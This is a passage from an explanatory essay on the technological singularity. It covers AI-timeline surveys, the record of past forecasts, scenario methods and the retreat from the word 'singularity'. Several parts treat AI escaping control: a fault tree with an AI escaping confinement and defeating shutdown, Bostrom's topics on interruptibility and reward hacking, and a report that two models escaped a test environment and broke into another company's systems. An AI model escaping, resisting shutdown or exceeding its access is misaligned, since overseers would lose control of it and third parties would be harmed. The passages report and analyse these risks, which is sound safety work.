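Respondents disagreed about the order of these milestones. One respondent quoted in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) thought that better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child. This proved a good guess, as language models were passing much harder exams by 2023 while still making mistakes that few children would make.

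The respondents were less perceptive about money. Most thought that $100 billion a year would bring human-level AI only slightly closer, and several thought it would slow the field by turning researchers into administrators. They expected progress to come from a few dedicated people with new theories. New ideas mattered, but much of the later progress came from training similar networks on far more computing power, which took annual spending on the scale of $100 billion.

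*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken in January 2011 at the first Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, which drew 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and its respondents self-selected.

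They also asked respondents how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One success on a question with two possible outcomes is very little evidence of skill, but hardly any other question in these early polls could be checked within a decade.

### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated the questionnaire with one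 camp.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for an even chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Two AGI conferences at Oxford | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
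| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, and that the AGI group was the most likely to reply. People nonetheless often quote the overall figures as the opinion of AI experts. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers and was by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow. The most-cited authors gave a median date ten years later and put the chance of superintelligence at about 50%.

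Some people also refused to answer because they rejected the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". To find out what non-respondents believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by email. Only three replied, all giving earlier dates than their group's average. This is weak evidence that non-respondents were not more sceptical than respondents, but the 25 who still did not answer were probably the ones whose views were closest to Dreyfus's.

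This kind of selection begins before anyone sends out a questionnaire. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts in a field and that optimistic forecasts are more likely to get published.

### Surveys of thousands

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, dealt with part of this problem by choosing respondents for their publications rather than their interest in the future. In 2016 she and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They repeated the survey in 2022, when 738 people answered (a 17% response rate), and in 2023, when they added four more publication venues and 2,778 answered (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

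Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last two surveys were about fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT appeared between them.

The 2023 survey paid each respondent $50, and the invitation described the subject only vaguely. Just 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, so few respondents were enthusiasts or campaigners. But people who worked in industry were underrepresented, with a share among respondents only 61% of their share among non-respondents. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply.

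The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of this. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The date for an even chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the answers should have been close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Researchers also put the even chance 17 years away when asked for the year matching a given probability, but 34 years away when asked for the probability by a given year. If such small changes move the answer by decades, most respondents probably did not have a settled forecast in mind.

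A 2019 survey supports this. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported a combined forecast of 2060, close to Grace's. Among a small group who had also answered the 2016 survey, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance.

Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, which they described as a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument for this "about even" odds of being broadly correct. Yet most respondents did not expect a sudden explosion. The median chance they gave that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% within two years of reaching human level, rising to 60% within thirty years.

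In 2026, forecasts still differed by about twenty years depending on who was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a standing panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this in 2050. The institute defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a different survey, in which the median forecaster expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. The project is known for a scenario of very fast progress, and people who chose to take its survey probably expected fast progress too.

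### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked at how earlier forecasts had turned out. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart, so most of the forecasters had to be badly wrong. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

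Forecasters have a reason to choose a date twenty years away, because it is near enough to make their work sound important and distant enough that they may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern weak evidence that experts prefer this range.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, and many people repeated the claim. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures. The new figures still showed a tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead, but it was strongest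 among AGI researchers, with 54% of their predictions in that range, against 27% of those by other AI researchers.

Armstrong and Sotala explained the difficulty by distinguishing grind from insight. People can forecast grind, meaning steady work on a known path, fairly well, but they cannot say when someone will have a new idea. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and they remarked that its age suggested a solution was not close. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

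### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Surveys record the dates people predict but not their reasons. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, therefore treats them as a record of current beliefs, since all the estimates could be wrong in the same way. Scenarios show the reasoning behind a forecast, because scenario writers have to explain how one development leads to another.

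Vinge's 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation is an early example. The foundation promotes thinking about the next ten thousand years, so he assumed for the sake of argument that no singularity would cut off the view. In what he called the Age of Failed Dreams, software never catches up with hardware. One huge software project after another collapses, the demand for better chips dries up, and nobody builds a strong AI. Stewart Brand's summary of the talk describes three ways in which history might then continue:

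- **A Return to MADness.** Environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation. (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction.) One bad afternoon sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, and humanity slowly dies out.
- **The Golden Age.** Population settles at about three billion, education spreads, and people live long enough to care about the coming centuries.
- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters and recoveries follow one another. Archaeologists become heroes because they can recover lost tools and old software.

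Vinge thought the last of these was the most likely. He concluded that the best insurance was to establish self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would help in all three futures. A strength of the method is that planners who cannot tell which future is coming can still look for a policy that works in several of them.

His starting assumption looks much less likely now that AI systems write a great deal of software. A war or a collapse could still happen, with or without a singularity.

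### A tree of causes

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used a more formal method, the fault tree, in their 2017 paper *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. Engineers developed this type of diagram in the 1960s for missile systems and later applied it to nuclear power stations. The analyst puts the accident at the top and asks what would have to happen to cause it, then asks the same about each cause. Some events need all of their causes (an "and" gate) and others need only one (an "or" gate). Barrett and Baum took their branches from published arguments about self-improving AI and added the points at which people could intervene.

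The tree below is a much smaller one in the same style. All of its probabilities are invented.

```
Catastrophe (needs all three): 0.2 × 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.018
├── A superintelligence arises (needs both): 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
│   ├── Someone builds an AI that can improve itself: 0.5
│   └── It goes on improving to superintelligence: 0.4
├── It has dangerous goals (needs either): 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44
│   ├── Its goals are wrong from the start: 0.3
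│   └── Its goals change as it improves itself: 0.2
└── Nobody stops it (needs both): 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
    ├── It escapes from its confinement: 0.5
    └── Attempts to shut it down fail: 0.4
```

The result, 1.8%, is only as reliable as the numbers that went into it. The structure of the calculation is more useful, because it helps to compare precautions. If engineers halve the chance that the AI escapes, the total also halves, to 0.9%, because a catastrophe requires an escape. If they instead halve the chance that the goals are wrong from the start, the total falls only to 1.3%, because the goals can still go wrong later.

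Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the events are independent, which is doubtful. A machine clever enough to escape is probably clever enough to prevent people from shutting it down. If every machine that could resist a shutdown could also escape, the chance that nobody stops it would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the total would double to 3.5%.

### A race between teams

A fault tree doesn't explain why people would take such risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman offered one explanation in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford report later published in *AI & Society*. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

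Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity between the teams. A rival's safe victory is therefore as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, while a team does not care who wins when enmity is 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake it only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − 0.2. Winning this way is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The rival therefore gives up if *s* is at most 0.2 divided by the enmity. With full enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 60% with an enmity of 0.5, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe.

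In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race to build AI, adding more teams increases the danger because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. They were surprised to find that giving teams more information also increases the danger, because teams that do not know how close the race is have less reason to cut corners.

The model explains why competition would push everyone to continue, as Vinge remarked, but it also shows what could change the outcome, which he did not. A treaty, a shared project or more trust between rivals would lower the enmity between them. The model's main weakness is its assumption that safety always slows development. In practice, customers may refuse a product they cannot rely on, and developers sometimes need safety research to make an AI system useful at all.

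### From a special issue to *AI 2027*

The journal *Information* took a less systematic approach in a special issue on the singularity, published mostly in 2018. In a lead paper, the editors argued that computers would never be smarter than their makers, since human intelligence includes emotion, purpose and humour as well as logic, and they invited others to agree or disagree. Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted the papers in *AI and the Singularity*. They include Roman Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh, "The Singularity May Be Near", and two papers by Baum on misinformation about superintelligence.

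Logan and Braga admitted that the issue contained more "wishful thinking and imagination" than trustworthy data, and wrote that nobody could yet reach a conclusion. Yet the same editorial concluded that AI would never entirely replace human intelligence. Their evidence was the 2017 discovery of gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars, in which an automated program rejected one detector's signal because of a glitch and a scientist found it by hand. That mistake is a good reason for people to check a program's work, but it does not show what later machines will be able to do.

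In the same issue, Grout (2018) suggested in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)* that forecasters should be judged on the developments they missed as well as on their correct and false predictions. For example, *Star Trek*'s writers foresaw something like the mobile phone but apparently not the internet. Grout also observed that some people define the singularity by the process that leads to it and others by its result, so they may never agree on whether it has happened.

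The best-known scenario since then is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario follows a fictional American company almost month by month. In March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than any person, by the autumn it has automated its research, and by the end of the year it has a superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company keeps racing against China and the machines kill everyone, and another in which it slows down and a small group of people stays in control.

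Not all of the story's authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, or even an average guess, though many readers took the story as a prediction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that one author, Eli Lifland, gave a median estimate of about 2031 for AGI.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares several futures. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that were reasonably independent, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast and whether a treaty limits the largest models. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

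They discarded combinations in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because they considered such futures unlikely. This is sensible for planning, but it means that the proportion of bad outcomes in such a set of scenarios is not evidence of how likely those outcomes are.

### Detail and fate

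Scenarios can be more persuasive than they should be, because adding detail often makes a story seem more likely. It actually makes the story less likely, since more things have to happen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States that year. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the break in relations alone.

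*AI 2027* is open to this criticism. Its vividness is not evidence that its events will happen. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has only an 11% chance of happening as told. The scenario's authors could fairly reply that they wrote it to show how the pieces might fit together, and that vague forecasts are harder to correct than a story with dates that can be checked.

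The other complaint is that scenarios present technology as fate and people as spectators. Avin insists that the futures we get will be "of our own making, by action or inaction". He also borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the way attention swings between paradise and extinction and misses everything in between. The complaint applies to Vinge's 1993 essay, because he held that the singularity would happen if it was possible. It doesn't apply to the race model, whose results depend on choices. It applies only partly to *AI 2027*, where the ending depends on a human decision but the race leading up to it looks inevitable. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself make governments race, so a scenario that describes a race may help to cause one.

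### The forecasts in December 2026

The table sets the main dated forecasts against the present.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1962 | 1978 | Wrong |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Wrong |
| Most common answer in a poll of 67 computer scientists: adult human level takes over 50 years | 1972 | After 2022 | Right |
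| Von Foerster: infinite population | 1960 | November 2026 | Wrong |
| Vinge's abstract: the technology for superhuman intelligence | 1993 | 2023 | Missed, on the usual reading |
| AI researchers: AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem | 2023 | Around mid-century | Happened about two decades early |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman coder, then superintelligence | 2025 | March and late 2027 | Open |
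| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Survey medians for human-level AI | 2009–2023 | 2040–2061 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |
| Walsh: machines surpass people | 2016 | About 2046–2056 | Open |

The clearest surprise was in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to Grace's survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem. In December 2026, the anonymous author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year ("Quantifying the mathocalypse", on the forum LessWrong).

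Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an expert panel's 2025 forecast of the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. Forecasters often score such answers by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is a perfect score. If the outcome is counted as a yes, the optimists score 0.04 and the pessimists 0.49.

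Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one batch of the problems soon after the survey closed.

These results do not show that the optimists are right about human-level AI. Mathematics and programming suit machines unusually well, because a computer can often check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Grace's definition covers every task, including wiring a house, and robots are still poor at such work. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups could make similar forecasts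 of the next year's test scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI would follow.

The evidence on self-improvement is new, and it matters more for the singularity than any test score. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast, as in Grace's question about an intelligence explosion. These calculations are only a rough guide, because AI might also do things that people would never have had time for.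 The rise within six months makes the early dates in the table harder to dismiss than they were in 2023.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast will probably be the easiest to settle. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by then. Under their rules, three judges each talk to every candidate for two hours. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a person took the model for the human 73% of the time. This does not decide the bet, because the conversations were much shorter than the rules require. Baum and the Goertzels had told their survey respondents to ignore this short version of the test.

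Vinge was right that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and his forecast that it would arrive by the end of 2030 is still open. People may find it hard to agree on whether it has come true, because AI already surpasses nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work and remains worse than most people at others, and Vinge never said how many abilities a machine would need. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 will be even harder to judge, because he defined the singularity as a profound transformation of human life and gave no test for it.

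## Why did many researchers stop using the word "singularity"?

Many researchers dropped the word in the 2010s because it had too many meanings and because other scientists associated it with Kurzweil's prophecies and films about killer robots. They wrote instead about an intelligence explosion, superintelligence or existential risk. These terms were already in use. Good had written about an "intelligence explosion" eighteen years before Vinge's column in *Omni*, and Bostrom had put "superintelligence" in the title of a paper in 1998.

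Most of the evidence for the change comes from what participants wrote about it, rather than from counts of how often the word appears in papers. For example, AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of AI, describes "singularity" as "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", meaning the researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend.

### The institute changes its name

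The best-known change of name was partly a business deal. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual summit to Singularity University, the Californian training company, and agreed to rename itself to avoid confusion between the two. On 30 January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers consulted in its market research had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). They also advised it to choose a very general name, because its work might change. The institute cited the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute as examples to follow, and promised that its mission would stay the same.

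The institute's work was already changing. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The institute had also given its courses on reasoning to another organisation, and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reports that Michael Anissimov, who had handled much of its public communications, left because of the sale and a change in communications strategy. The same newsletter describes a workshop where four people studied how a formal system could assign probabilities to statements about itself without producing paradoxes. This problem matters for a machine that has to reason about its own design, but researchers can check the mathematics without believing in a singularity.

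In the market research, researchers the institute wanted to recruit said they preferred an employer whose name did not commit them to one side of an argument. Their comments are better evidence that researchers disliked the old name than the renaming itself, which the sale made necessary.

### Too many meanings and the wrong associations

Bostrom avoided the word in *Superintelligence* (2014) because people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He also distanced himself from Kurzweil's evidence, because he thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously than curves fitted to past growth.

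Eden had made the first of these complaints after his own project, and thought that confusing dangerous machines with enhanced people had helped undermine the legitimacy of the whole debate. He also blamed *Terminator* and *The Matrix* for leading the public to think "singularity" meant a war against hostile robots. Nearly all serious authors rejected that story and worried instead about machines that were indifferent to people. Critics still attacked the films' plots, and some attributed those plots to authors who had tried to distance themselves from them.

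Researchers probably gave up the word more because of its associations than because it was ambiguous. Ambiguity alone can't explain the change, since Yudkowsky's institute kept "singularity" in its name for five years after he described the word's three meanings in 2007. Researchers also still use "artificial general intelligence", although almost every survey defines it differently. Associations also hurt the word "transhumanist". The futurist group behind Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* still uses "singularity", but it moved "transhumanist" into the background of a book planned for 2020 because the word "tends to provoke many hostile reactions".

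Changing the term did not always remove the old associations. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence wrote that the back story of Bostrom's book was still the singularity, which he called "a new religion for the areligious".

### An open letter on AI research

The language of safety was more successful. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, held a private conference for AI researchers and specialists in law, economics and risk. The institute and Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). An open letter followed on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, and the total later passed 11,000.

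The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), argues that AI is progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, so researchers should work on making it beneficial as well as more capable. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the terms "singularity", "superintelligence" or "existential risk".

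People who disagreed about the singularity could therefore sign the same text. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed it, as did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who in 2009 had reported the AI society's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Toby Walsh signed a year before he published six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, pioneers of modern neural networks, and Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University. The society's magazine printed the letter at the end of the year in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

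These signatures show only that the signatories agreed safety research was worthwhile. Researchers also still discussed superintelligence. In a longer article with the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out possible research projects and discussed an intelligence explosion in the section on the long term. Readers could support the short letter without taking a position on that section.

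The new vocabulary clearly helped with AI researchers, but its effect on donors is uncertain. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research of this kind within days of the letter, but he had already warned publicly about superintelligence and needed no persuading. Peter Thiel had funded the Singularity Institute before it dropped "singularity" from its name.

### What the White House decided in 2016

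The White House released a report called *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The officials summarised Good's argument fairly and gave both names for its result, "intelligence explosion" and "singularity". They concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints the relevant passages.

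The officials had two reasons. Private-sector experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away. The officials thought that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for some research on the longer term.

This was sensible advice about what to do first, but it left out policies that make sense only if the fears are justified. Ord lists several that might be needed if AI systems improve their successors, such as monthly limits on increases in capabilities and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Governments would need years to negotiate such rules, so the right time to start depends on how likely the danger is. Bill Hibbard, who had wanted the 2006 summit to discuss regulation, objected to the report's remark that many people compared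 the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, preferred a comparison with the first appearance of life on Earth.

President Obama also treated the singularity as a distant concern. In a *Wired* interview quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, he said most people were not "worrying about singularity" but about whether a machine would take their job.

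The government had asked for comments before writing its report, and the replies show that "superintelligence" was not much more respectable than "singularity" among AI researchers. Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, the main society of AI researchers, said that most of them were sceptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom's book described it. But he also called for urgent research to make AI safer, and for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of a computing society, said that superintelligence and the technological singularity were decades away and might never happen. He blamed science fiction and "celebrity non-experts" for the public's fears.

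Bostrom's own reply was much more practical than his book. He proposed four research topics that he called "shovel ready":

- **Scalable oversight.** How can a system behave as though people were watching it closely when they can check only some of its work?
- **Interruptibility.** How can designers remove a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it?
- **Reward hacking.** How can they prevent it from meeting the letter of its objective in a harmful way, for example by causing problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them?
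- **Value learning.** How can it work out what people want when they give no direct feedback and are not perfectly rational?

Bostrom chose these topics because of his concerns about the long term, but researchers could start work on them with the systems of 2016.

### Where people still used the word

Economists could keep using the word because they gave it a measurable definition. Nordhaus used it to mean economic growth above 20% a year. Ord uses it only for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and says futurists often use it "with an almost mystical undertone".

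Lawyers borrowed the word for a different idea. The Canadian law professor Benjamin Alarie proposed that a "legal singularity" would arrive when much more data and better methods of analysing it "make legal uncertainty obsolete". Anyone could then find out in advance how the law applied to a case. Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, quotes Alarie's statement that Kurzweil inspired the idea but that it differs from his, and adds that it could come about gradually and would not require superintelligence. In principle, lawyers could also test for it clearly by checking whether a program's predictions match what judges decide. But it may be unreachable, because parliaments keep passing new laws and judges often disagree about the facts as well as the law.

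According to Transpolitica, Singularity University used the word even more loosely, for almost any rapid disruption by a new technology, such as digital cameras replacing film. The word remained common in public debate in Japan. The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda wrote a popular book about the "2045 problem", named after Kurzweil's date, and Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology investor SoftBank, often spoke about the singularity. The institute at Aoyama Gakuin University and the Japan Society of Singularity Studies both had the word in their names.

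The heads of AI companies also brought the word back into the news. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon and that take-off had begun (quoted in *奥特曼马斯克豪言*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻). He described the use of AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he expected the change to feel gradual, with each wonder soon becoming routine.

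Altman went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about such a moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Musk agreed with him within days, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (凤凰网, 2026). In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had more cautiously placed AI in the "foothills" of the singularity.

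The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and found that none fitted. He wrote that people had not merged with computers and could still see some way into the future. They could also still shut AI systems down, he said, but mostly chose not to out of greed.

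Marcus is right about the missing definition, and he also calls Altman's essay self-contradictory. Altman's event horizon metaphor is odd, because Vinge used the black hole to say that nobody can see what lies beyond, whereas Altman claimed to have passed the boundary and then forecast the next few years. His forecast that 2026 would bring systems that could produce new insights was good. Marcus's point about shutting the systems down is weaker. Vinge argued that competition would keep people from stopping, which is close to what Marcus describes. Vinge never argued that people would lack an off switch at this stage.

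### Did the questions change too?

Researchers kept making many of the same claims under new names. Bostrom avoided "singularity" but quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion in his first chapter, and the renamed institute kept its mission. *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a hostile article in Current Affairs, credits Kurzweil with making the idea popular and Bostrom with making it respectable. David Thorstad called his 2024 paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", although Bostrom, one of his main targets, had stopped using the word ten years earlier. Thorstad's objections about growth apply whichever term is used.

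However, two parts of the older idea did fade. The first was Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity, which is hard to reconcile with trying to reduce existential risk. The second was intelligence amplification. "Superintelligence" can include enhanced people, but the researchers who adopted the term wrote mostly about machines. This removed the ambiguity that had troubled Eden, but they also neglected the route to superhuman intelligence that Vinge had thought easier.

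The new vocabulary also made it easier to study parts of the problem separately. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Researchers can investigate why this happened, and whether a new training method prevents it, without deciding whether a singularity is coming. The White House's 2016 report had also listed possible milestones towards general AI. One was a single method that worked in areas previously needing separate ones, which large neural networks have since largely provided. Another was a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person, which nobody has yet built.

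Most papers of 2025 and 2026 on AI that improves AI use "recursive self-improvement" or "intelligence explosion", though a few mathematical ones still have "singularity" in their titles. Ord says he follows the recent literature in choosing "recursive self-improvement", a term he traces to Yudkowsky in 2001. But he uses it very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where machines do all of it, and cases where the gains soon run out. In this sense recursive self-improvement has already begun, whether or not Good's explosion follows. Many recent models also track efficiency instead of intelligence, which is much harder to measure. This narrower question is easier to test, but it leaves out the possibility that interested Good most, a machine that thinks better than its makers.

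"Intelligence explosion" is also starting to acquire several meanings. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect "the next intelligence explosion" to be social, like the evolution of multicellular life and of human culture. They think AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. Good used the term for a machine that designs a better machine, so a reader who knows only his definition could easily misunderstand them.

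The disagreements about AGI may also have deeper causes than vocabulary. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. Their argument fits the question they concentrate on, whether AGI would transform society, because people answer it partly by choosing a historical comparison such as electricity or the steam engine. It fits less well with the question of how much AI speeds up AI research, since a company can measure this by timing engineers on the same tasks with and without AI.
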